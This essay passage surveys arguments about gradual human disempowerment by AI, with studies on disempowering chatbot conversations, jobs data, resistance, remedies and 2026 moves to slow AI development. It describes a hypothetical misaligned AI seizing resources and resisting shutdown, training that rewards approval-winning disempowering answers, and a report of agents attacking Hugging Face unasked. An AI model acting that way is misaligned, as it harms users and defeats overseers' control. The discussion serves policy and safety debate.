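Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might seriously distort someone's picture of reality, occurred in about one conversation in 1,300. About one in 2,100 showed signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief, and about one in 5,600 showed signs that a user had taken an action they regretted. The last two figures are probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went wrong.

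In some disturbing cases, users asked AI for the exact wording of romantic messages, sent them, and came back for the next instruction. A few later wrote things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for this kind of harm, compared with less than 1 per cent in software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

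In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. So did conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs, though conversations that ended in regret received much less. A company that trained its AI simply to win approval could therefore make the problem worse, much as buyers' tastes harmed pugs. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model of the kind developers use to score answers during training, and found that it neither favoured nor discouraged disempowering answers overall.

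Among the conversations that users rated, those with this potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. People may have started to trust AI with more personal problems, or the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed.

All of this falls far short of gradual disempowerment. A man who lets Claude write to his girlfriend has given up a decision, but his employer still needs him and he can still vote. Sharma and colleagues suggest the two might be linked, because people working with AI could outcompete people working alone, even if the work they produced with AI no longer reflected their own values. That is plausible, but the study did not test it.

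The evidence on jobs is closer to the hypothesis but mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied American payroll records, adjusting for changes at individual firms. They reported in 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations had no such decline. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 workers to official records and found that any effect of chatbots on earnings or hours was no larger than about 1 per cent. Their data ended in 2024, so the study doesn't cover the more capable models that came later.

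Neither study shows that the economy is ceasing to need people. According to Kulveit and colleagues, workers' share of American income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. A lasting fall well below that would be much better evidence for their hypothesis than a shortage of junior jobs. They also suggest tracking how many major company decisions AI makes and how much popular culture comes mainly from AI.

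It is also unclear how much influence people would have to lose before they counted as disempowered. Even for military AI, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. Until researchers agree on one, believers can treat almost any new use of AI as an early sign of disempowerment, and sceptics can dismiss almost any evidence as insufficient.

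### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will change the world about as slowly as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products from it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Electric power barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, largely because owners had to redesign their factories to benefit from it. Hospitals, courts and banks may take even longer to adopt AI, because mistakes there can do serious harm and the law requires caution.

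Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge. They think more and more jobs will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. They expect audits and automatic limits to provide further protection. They also doubt that competition always rewards recklessness. Cruise, a self-driving taxi company, lost its permit in California after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and its owner later closed the taxi business, while Waymo, a more cautious rival, expanded.

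This is a good reply to anyone who expects people to lose control within a few years, but slow adoption only delays gradual disempowerment. Electricity took decades to spread, and now almost no city can manage without it. The Cruise example also depends on the harm being easy to see. A regulator can suspend a company after a crash, but no single event marks when voters or workers have lost most of their influence. Bainbridge also found that people are bad at supervising machines.

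The disagreement is narrower than it seems, because Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about mass surveillance, concentrated power and the erosion of democracy. They see these as political problems that people already know something about, and do not expect them to lead to a permanent loss of control.

### Resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes a society that slides into disaster with little resistance. He calls their scenarios technologically deterministic. In his view, they include many ways a problem can make itself worse but no way for people's reactions to slow it down.

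Jedlička expects conflict instead. He cites the Luddites and the English farm workers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI. People whose jobs AI threatens are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. He imagines a struggle between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or freedom because of it. The outcome could also vary by region, since the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions.

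His most original idea is that fear of advanced AI might change society before the AI arrives. If enough people believe that machines are about to take over, they may force governments to restrict AI, which would prevent the takeover they feared. He calls such an upheaval a social singularity, by analogy with the technological singularity, the point at which some people expect machines to start improving themselves beyond human control.

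Jedlička is right that people will fight back, but he exaggerates how much the others ignore this. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries and argues that society's ability to correct itself weakens over time. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people slowly learned to resist spam and online propaganda, and they worry that AI will change culture faster than people can adapt. They also think people can still change course, which a strict determinist would deny.

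The real disagreement is about whether resistance would succeed, which depends heavily on when it happens. A general strike can stop a country if the strikers do 60 per cent of its work, but would achieve little if they did 5 per cent. The screenwriters won limits on how studios could use AI because the studios still needed their scripts. The Luddites also fought while employers still needed workers, but the army defeated them. History therefore supports Jedlička's prediction of conflict more than the hope that conflict will protect people.

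He concedes much of this. He writes that governments might crush a revolt and end up stronger, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. He also warns that past escapes from dangerous technologies do not guarantee another.

### Which warnings about AI need the techno-skeptic claims?

The best-known argument about AI and catastrophe doesn't depend on any of the techno-skeptics' five claims. It starts from the idea that a machine can be extremely intelligent whatever its goals are. A machine can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off, so one with the wrong goal might seize resources and resist control. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips kills everyone because people might turn it off and their bodies contain useful atoms. This could happen even if every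 other technology were safe and easy to give up, and the laboratory building the machine were careful and had no rivals.

The table compares this argument with the others. "Helps" means that a claim strengthens the argument but that the argument could succeed without it.

| Argument about AI | No one steers technology | Technology is hard to decline | People lose skills | Failures cascade | Competition rewards danger |
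|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI seizes control | No | Helps | No | Helps | Helps |
| Rival developers neglect safety | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Selection favours selfish AI | Yes | Helps | No | No | Yes |
| Small harms build up to collapse | No | Helps | Helps | Yes | Helps |
| Gradual disempowerment | Yes | Yes | Helps | No | Yes |

Gradual disempowerment depends on three of the five claims: that people cannot steer AI, cannot decline it, and cannot stop competing with one another over it. If any of these were false, people could keep enough human work and human decisions to protect themselves. Lost skills matter less, because AI can replace people who have kept their skills. Chess grandmasters play better than ever but still cannot beat a good chess program, so an employer who only wanted to win games would not hire a grandmaster.

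But Kulveit and colleagues need these claims only for AI. They accept that earlier technology generally made people better off, which they explain by noting that most machines made workers more productive without making them unnecessary. Longer lives and falling poverty are therefore not evidence against their hypothesis. Someone can also find the hypothesis convincing while rejecting Kaczynski's view that industrial society was a disaster from the start.

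Techno-skeptics add to the debate about AI a scenario in which things go wrong even if every machine does what its owner wants. A company can replace its staff with perfectly obedient AI, and a government can do the same with its police. Making AI obedient would prevent the paperclip disaster, but it might speed up gradual disempowerment, because employers would trust an obedient machine with more work. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks and notes that leading AI companies typically assess their models for capabilities relevant to the sudden kind.

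### Do warnings about AI repeat Kaczynski?

After Kaczynski died in 2023, Pessimists Archive, a newsletter that collects old fears about new technology, noted that his scenarios would sound familiar to anyone following current worries about AI. It argued that Kaczynski amplifies "AI doomerism", that his forecast of technological unemployment had failed, and that more people had jobs than ever.

The drift into dependence that Kaczynski described is recognisably the beginning of gradual disempowerment, but this agreement does not show that either account is wrong. In 1863, Butler raised the idea of machines ruling people, and Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, expected intelligent machines to take control eventually. Neither Kaczynski's crimes nor Turing's achievements are evidence about whether the idea is true.

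The employment figures are better evidence than people's beliefs, because they describe the world. They count against Kaczynski's claim that simpler machines were already creating a growing surplus of workers. However, his worst scenarios assumed machines that could do everything better than people, and no such machines existed in 2023. Population growth alone would also have raised the number of people in work, since the world gained more than two billion people between 1995 and 2023.

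Many people who warn about AI disagree with Kaczynski about nearly everything else. Bostrom helped found the World Transhumanist Association, which promoted using technology to improve human bodies and minds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known pessimist about AI, started his research institute in 2000 to speed up the creation of superintelligent machines, but changed his mind when he concluded they would be dangerous by default. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, defends technological progress in general in *My techno-optimism* (2023) but thinks AI calls for unusual caution.

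Pessimists Archive concludes that "technological stasis is almost never the answer". That is a fair reply to Kaczynski, who wanted to end industrial society, but most people who warn about AI are not proposing stasis. A commenter on the article agrees that stopping all technology is almost never right, but thinks people could do without progress in a few exceptionally dangerous fields, such as nuclear weapons.

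## What should be done if the argument is partly right?

Someone who accepts part of the techno-skeptic argument can choose among remedies that range from storing tinned food to abolishing industry. A good remedy would reduce the danger without sacrificing too much, and someone would be able to carry it out. The table roughly compares the options.

| Remedy | Would it reduce the danger? | Main cost | Who could carry it out? |
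|---|---|---|---|
| End industrial society | Only until someone rebuilt it | Deaths on an enormous scale | Nobody |
| Give up particular technologies | Yes, if others can check | Lost benefits, intrusive inspections | Governments and scientists, in the easier cases |
| Let each community choose | Mainly within the community | Lower incomes, pressure on dissenters | Close-knit groups |
| Develop defences first | Partly | Research money | Any government or rich donor |
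| Keep fallbacks | Yes, for breakdowns | Training and spare capacity | Firms, if someone makes them |
| Slow AI | Perhaps, by buying time | Delayed benefits, a smaller lead | Developers for weeks, governments for longer |

### Ending industrial society

Kaczynski wanted a revolution against the industrial system. He admitted that it would cause great suffering, because there were too many people to feed without advanced technology, but he thought freedom and dignity mattered more than a long life.

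His own claim about dependence is the best objection to this. Suppose the end of industry killed a quarter of humanity, about 2 billion people. Counting only people alive today, keeping industry would cause as many expected deaths only if it had a 25 per cent chance of killing everyone. People who care about future generations should give extinction more weight, but a revolution would not remove the risk of extinction if survivors rebuilt the technology that created it.

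Kaczynski thought the survivors of a collapse might not rebuild industry for a long time. He pointed out that the Islamic world, India and East Asia were about as advanced as Europe in the late Middle Ages but did not industrialise. He also saw no use in worrying about what might happen in 500 or 1,000 years. But survivors, unlike medieval people, would already know what industry can do, and his own theory of selection predicts that the first region to make tractors and rifles again would force its neighbours to follow.

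He accepted that the revolution would have to be worldwide. But if, as he believed, people cannot agree to limit even one dangerous technology, it is hard to see how they could all agree to give up industry and keep to it.

### Anti-technology violence and the new Luddites

Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence at the University of Bath, describes three violent movements in *Stop the Machines* (2025). Insurrectionary anarchists see technology as a tool of domination, eco-extremists attack people in the name of wild nature, and eco-fascists combine environmentalism with racism. All three oppose technology but want incompatible societies. Other attackers have no developed ideology. In 2020, for example, arsonists damaged dozens of British phone masts after a false rumour linked 5G to Covid-19.

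Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports the view that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. This claim about motives would be hard to test, but it is plausible, because someone who believes that voting and protest cannot affect the future has less reason to stick to them.

The violence has caused suffering and achieved very little. Kaczynski's bombs killed a computer-shop owner, an advertising executive and a timber lobbyist, but are not known to have delayed any technology.

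The neo-Luddite revival is a separate and lawful movement. In Brooklyn, teenagers founded a Luddite Club whose members swap smartphones for flip phones. Writers such as Brian Merchant want workers to have a say in how employers use machines, which is close to what the original Luddites wanted. Opposition to data centres is much broader. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that many American communities are trying to block data centres and that candidates of both parties are distancing themselves from them. Many opponents worry about farmland, water or electricity bills and do not object to technology itself. A town that blocks a data centre protects its own water, but the company can usually build elsewhere.

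### Giving up particular technologies

Joy proposed "relinquishment," meaning that people would stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge in genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Ray Kurzweil, whose book had alarmed Joy, replied that only a totalitarian state could enforce such a broad ban, and that the ban would drive the work underground, where less responsible people would do it. Kurzweil preferred narrow bans, such as one on tiny machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

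Either kind of ban needs verification. Joy hoped that scientists would take an oath like the one doctors take and report colleagues who broke it. Inspectors can also help. Those working under the Chemical Weapons Convention confirmed that by 2023 countries had destroyed all of their declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes. But Syria had not declared everything, and its forces used sarin after it joined. The treaty against biological weapons has no inspectors. The United States rejected a plan for them in 2001, partly because it feared that inspections would expose its companies' secrets.

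How well inspection works depends on how long the forbidden work takes. If inspectors have a one-in-five chance each year of discovering a secret project, a ten-year project has an 11 per cent chance of staying hidden throughout, but a one-year project has an 80 per cent chance. Nuclear programmes usually take many years and need large plants, whereas forbidden biological work may take less time and fit in a small laboratory.

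#### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things have a handedness, like gloves, and all known life uses the same versions. A mirror bacterium, which nobody can build yet, would be made of the opposite ones. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which rely on recognising and cutting up molecules of the usual handedness. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them. The scientists, some of whom had hoped to make a mirror cell themselves, asked researchers not to make one, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe.

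A mirror bacterium could not digest most ordinary food, which is one reason to doubt the danger. The group answered that some nutrients have no handedness, so the bacterium might still grow. Researchers cannot safely settle this by releasing one.

Much of the debate is now about where research should stop. Mirror molecules are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly, and the 2024 group did not want to ban them. A mirror ribosome, a copy of the cell's protein-making machinery, would let chemists produce such molecules more easily but would also be a large step towards a whole mirror cell. Banning it would therefore give up some medical benefit for a wider margin of safety.

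Mirror bacteria are about as favourable a case for relinquishment as anyone could hope for. The scientists estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, few laboratories could attempt one, and a country that made one would gain no obvious advantage. If scientists cannot agree to leave mirror bacteria alone, there is little hope for harder cases, though an agreement would show only that people can give up something dangerous before anyone depends on it.

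### How the Amish choose

The Old Order Amish of North America decide whether to accept a technology by asking what it would do to their community. Each church district, usually 20 to 40 families, has a set of mostly unwritten rules called the Ordnung. Twice a year, before communion, members meet and say whether they still agree with it.

The Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, separated two uses of the telephone, a kind of separation Ellul thought impossible. Some families had telephones at home in the early twentieth century, but the church banned the phones around 1910 because calls brought gossip and replaced visits. Families later asked for a phone they could use to reach a doctor, and many districts allowed a shared one in a small shed away from the houses. People could then call for help without incoming calls interrupting dinner.

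Kelly, the *Wired* co-founder, has described how some districts test a new device. A member asks the bishop for permission to try it. The neighbours watch how it affects his family and his dealings with them, and he must be ready to give it up if they dislike the effects.

The method has worked for the Amish by their own standards. Their population doubles about every 20 years, and most of their children choose to join the church as adults. But the community gains control over its way of life by limiting what each member can do. Children leave school at about 14, and families may shun baptised members who break the rules.

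It would be hard to run a whole economy the Amish way. Amish furniture makers can charge more for work done by old methods, but a chip manufacturer that refused better equipment would lose its customers. The Amish also use outside hospitals, and they can decline the technologies that decide wars because an army they refuse to join uses those technologies to protect them from invasion.

Parts of the method would transfer more easily. A hospital could try an AI system in one department, measure how well doctors work without it after six months, and only then decide whether to keep it. This trial would require few resources and would catch some cases of deskilling before everyone relied on the system.

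### Changing the order of inventions

Even if people can't stop an invention, they may be able to change which technologies arrive before it. Bostrom proposed in 2002 that societies delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a policy he called differential technological development.

Suppose a cheap way to make dangerous viruses arrives in year 10 and a good defence in year 15, and the risk of a disaster in between is 2 per cent a year. The total risk over those five years is about 10 per cent. If researchers bring the defence forward by three years, the total falls to about 4 per cent. Delaying the weapon by three years would have the same effect. Changing the timing reduces the risk even if the Mechanize founders are right that every invention on the tech tree will arrive eventually.

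In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink, Allan Dafoe and colleagues distinguished three kinds of technology worth speeding up. The first makes a dangerous technology safer, such as a reactor that shuts itself down. The second defends against a dangerous technology, as vaccines do. The third replaces it, as new refrigerants replaced CFCs.

It is hard to know which technologies are protective. Software that finds security flaws helps whoever uses it first. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop the method of training AI on human preferences partly for safety, but the method also made chatbots far easier to sell. A government that backed the wrong project could leave itself less time to prepare for dangerous technologies.

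#### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin's version, defensive acceleration or d/acc, is also meant to avoid central control. He wants faster work on defences that people can use without trusting an authority, such as air filters, vaccines, secure software and local power supplies. He argues that people can live freely where defence is easy, and often cites the Swiss, whose mountains helped them stay independent.

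Buterin objects that a central body powerful enough to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI would itself be dangerous. In polls he ran on Twitter, majorities preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to having a single group control it. His followers are not a typical sample, but the result shows that an optimist can fear a monopoly on AI more than a delay.

The great advantage of this remedy is that cheap defences can help without everyone's agreement. A country can clean the air in its schools whatever its rivals do. It can also check orders for dangerous genetic sequences, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that the United States now has a national policy on this. But d/acc can't protect against a threat that has no defence. Buterin accepted this in 2025, when he suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a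 year or two. Large AI chips would need weekly permission from several international bodies, which would have to grant it to all of them or none, so that nobody could use it to favour a friend.

### Keeping fallbacks

Fallbacks are less ambitious, but their value is easier to demonstrate. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Workers drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand, and restored power within about six hours. In 2017, malware wiped most of the shipping company Maersk's computers and nearly every copy of the directory that controlled its network. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken it offline before the attack.

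Maersk was lucky to have a disconnected copy, but any company can keep one deliberately. Households can keep a backup too. The Dutch central bank advises each adult to keep €70 in cash at home in case electronic payments fail for three days.

Fallbacks cost money every year and usually go unused. If a country spent $500 million a year on fallbacks that would halve the damage from a week-long blackout costing $50 billion, they would be worth the money as long as such a blackout happened more often than once in 50 years. But a single company gets only part of that benefit, and a competitor that spends less on spare parts and training in manual operation can charge less until something breaks. So fallbacks tend to need a regulator to require them, as pilot training did.

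Networks can be too separate. Most of Texas has its own electricity grid with few links to its neighbours. When a winter storm disabled many of the state's power stations in February 2021, the grid could import very little power, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. Networks are safer with links that can disconnect quickly and reconnect afterwards, as France's links with Spain did in 2025.

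None of these measures helps much against a deliberate race to build more dangerous technology. For example, a manual switch is useful if a computer fails, but it doesn't help a country compete with a rival that has better computers.

### Slowing AI

In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training their most powerful AI systems for six months. No leading developer is known to have done so. In 2026 the demand came from employees of leading AI companies, in an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

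Amodei said he changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He thought a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research. Some of the coordination would need government support because competition law, for example, generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

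The government did not want to help. The next day, President Trump said he wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins", and he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" (Superville and Tang). *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (CBS News, 2026) reports that he thought the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT". In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) describes Congress as divided and inactive, and expects no important legislation before a major incident.

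Trump agreed on voluntary safety standards with leading technology companies on 29 September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December and have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. Audits might catch a dangerous model, but none of these milestones limits how fast companies can build new models.

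Most Americans seem to want AI to develop more slowly. IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026) cites a September survey of 2,140 adults in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly. The survey did not establish which laws they would support.

#### What the developers did

In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls the pause a "real competitive cost" and objects that the company has to make such decisions without knowing what standards its rivals follow. It proposes adjustable limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence and says developers should prove their safeguards before passing each threshold.

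A threshold needs a measure. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_N$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N)^{-1/N}$$

A model that always gave the correct word a one-in-eight chance would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower score. OpenAI has published how its scores have improved. But companies can compare scores only if they test on the same text and none of them has trained on it. They can also make a model much more capable through later training that barely changes its perplexity, or even raises it. OpenAI accepts that regulators would need other tests as well.

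Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", but he asks for a law that would force every leading developer to slow down. One of his proposals would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Another would let regulators block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants a law because a single company that ignored voluntary rules could endanger everyone.

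Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Eli Lifland (2026) modelled the effects of such measures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He estimates that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. In his model, the 14-day wait, if it stayed in force, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from a model of unprecedented events, so they are better for comparing the measures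 than for predicting dates.

#### Could anyone check?

*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The critic does believe something was delayed, because the company mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences.

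Outsiders have some information about what AI companies are doing. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, study its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic, which was asking everyone to slow down, was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. An evaluator with that kind of access could also confirm whether a training run had started, which would address much of the newsletter's complaint.

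Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a more basic criticism of Amodei's plan for Anthropic to lead so that rivals will copy its safety practices, which Amodei calls a race to the top. Mowshowitz argues that a leading company also makes its rivals build powerful AI faster, and that Anthropic's standards are too low to justify that acceleration. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and neither of them has measured which effect is larger.

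#### Would China overtake?

Trump objects that China would gain whatever America gave up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers would slow down too, because they learn so much from American models. It estimates that they are 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. On these figures, American restrictions would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it.

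Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to get an international agreement. If China refused, he would continue as slowly as the United States could without losing. Both analyses could be right, since the United States may be able to gain some months for safety research by itself but would need China to agree to a slowdown if the research takes a decade.

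#### Can competitors restrain themselves?

Kaczynski's theory predicts that a cautious competitor will lose to a reckless one, but so far caution has not ruined anyone. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI, although Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy them that day. OpenAI paused in September and was releasing new models again by November.

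But the delays were short enough for developers to bear. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week pause uses up a good part of a typical lead, and a year-long pause would leave a company well behind. The biggest sacrifice he claims is holding back a model called Mythos from February to June, which he thinks probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. If so, a company can give up some of its lead for safety. No leading developer has yet shown that it would stay paused while a rival overtook it, and both Amodei and OpenAI are asking for common rules so that they don't have to face that choice.
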